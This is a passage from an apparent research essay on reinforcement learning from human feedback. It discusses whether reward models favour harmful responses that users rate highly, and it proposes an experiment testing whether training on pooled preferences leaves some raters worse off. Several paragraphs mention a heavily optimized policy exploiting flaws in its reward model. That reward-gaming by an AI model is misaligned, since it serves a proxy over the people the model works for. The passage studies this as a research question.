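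A person's immediate rating may therefore differ from the one she would give after seeing the consequences. But the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a safer answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which response the user liked.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a standard reward model would favor this kind of response. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite it, they generated 32 responses and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses barely changed how often the chosen one was harmful. This is mildly reassuring, since raw user feedback would have suggested a stronger preference for harmful responses. But the reward model did little to discourage them, and training a policy directly might find some that this test didn't.

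### An experiment that could settle the question

Testing whether pooled training leaves raters worse off requires the same people to judge the reference policy and policies optimized to different degrees on pooled preferences. *PRISM-X* comes fairly close, since each participant tried both an ordinary Llama model and the version fine-tuned on everyone's ratings. Participants clearly preferred the fine-tuned version on average, but a sizable minority could still have preferred the original. The study also didn't vary how strongly the pooled model was optimized.

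A fuller experiment could start with 1,000 raters, using a persistent identifier to link each comparison to its rater. Researchers would fit one pooled reward to all the comparisons and use it to train four policies, lowering the KL coefficient each time. The last policy should be trained hard enough that it visibly exploits the reward model, as Meta's most heavily optimized version did. Each rater would then see pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the reference policy and one from a trained policy, without knowing which was which.

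With 20 pairs for each policy, the experiment would need 80,000 judgments. That is a lot, but Community Alignment already contains more than 200,000. Some prompts should come from the raters' own use of chatbots and others from a shared list that includes topics where their interests conflict, such as financial aid. The researchers should report results for the two sets separately.

Counting the raters who choose the reference policy's response more often would overstate how many are worse off. Suppose every rater prefers the trained policy's response 60 percent of the time. About 13 percent of them would still, by chance, choose the reference policy's response in more than half of their 20 comparisons.

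A second session would help distinguish bad luck from a real loss. If the raters who seemed worse off were just unlucky, only about 13 percent of them would again choose the reference policy more often. If they really preferred its responses 60 percent of the time, about 76 percent would. Some pairs should also appear in both sessions, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency is systematic.

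Raters would also need to say how much better one response is than the other. A student may slightly prefer the trained policy on 19 questions but lose far more on a twentieth, about financial aid. Each rater can use her own scale.

Comparing results across training strengths could show why raters end up worse off. If their preferences conflict, the share of raters who are worse off should stop rising as training gets stronger, while the trained policy keeps winning most comparisons with the reference policy. If the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the share should keep rising and the policy should eventually lose most of those comparisons. A share close to zero at every strength would be strong evidence against the claim that training on pooled preferences harms raters, at least on the prompts tested.

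Another useful experiment would be to train a policy on the average of separately estimated individual rewards. If that policy leaves just as many raters worse off, better averaging won't protect them, and developers would need welfare floors or different answers for different people.

Finally, the researchers should contact raters again a few weeks after the raters act on a chatbot's advice. Some will probably regret following advice they had rated highly. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the first rating or the later one counts as a rater's true reward, because the share of raters who are worse off could depend on that choice.
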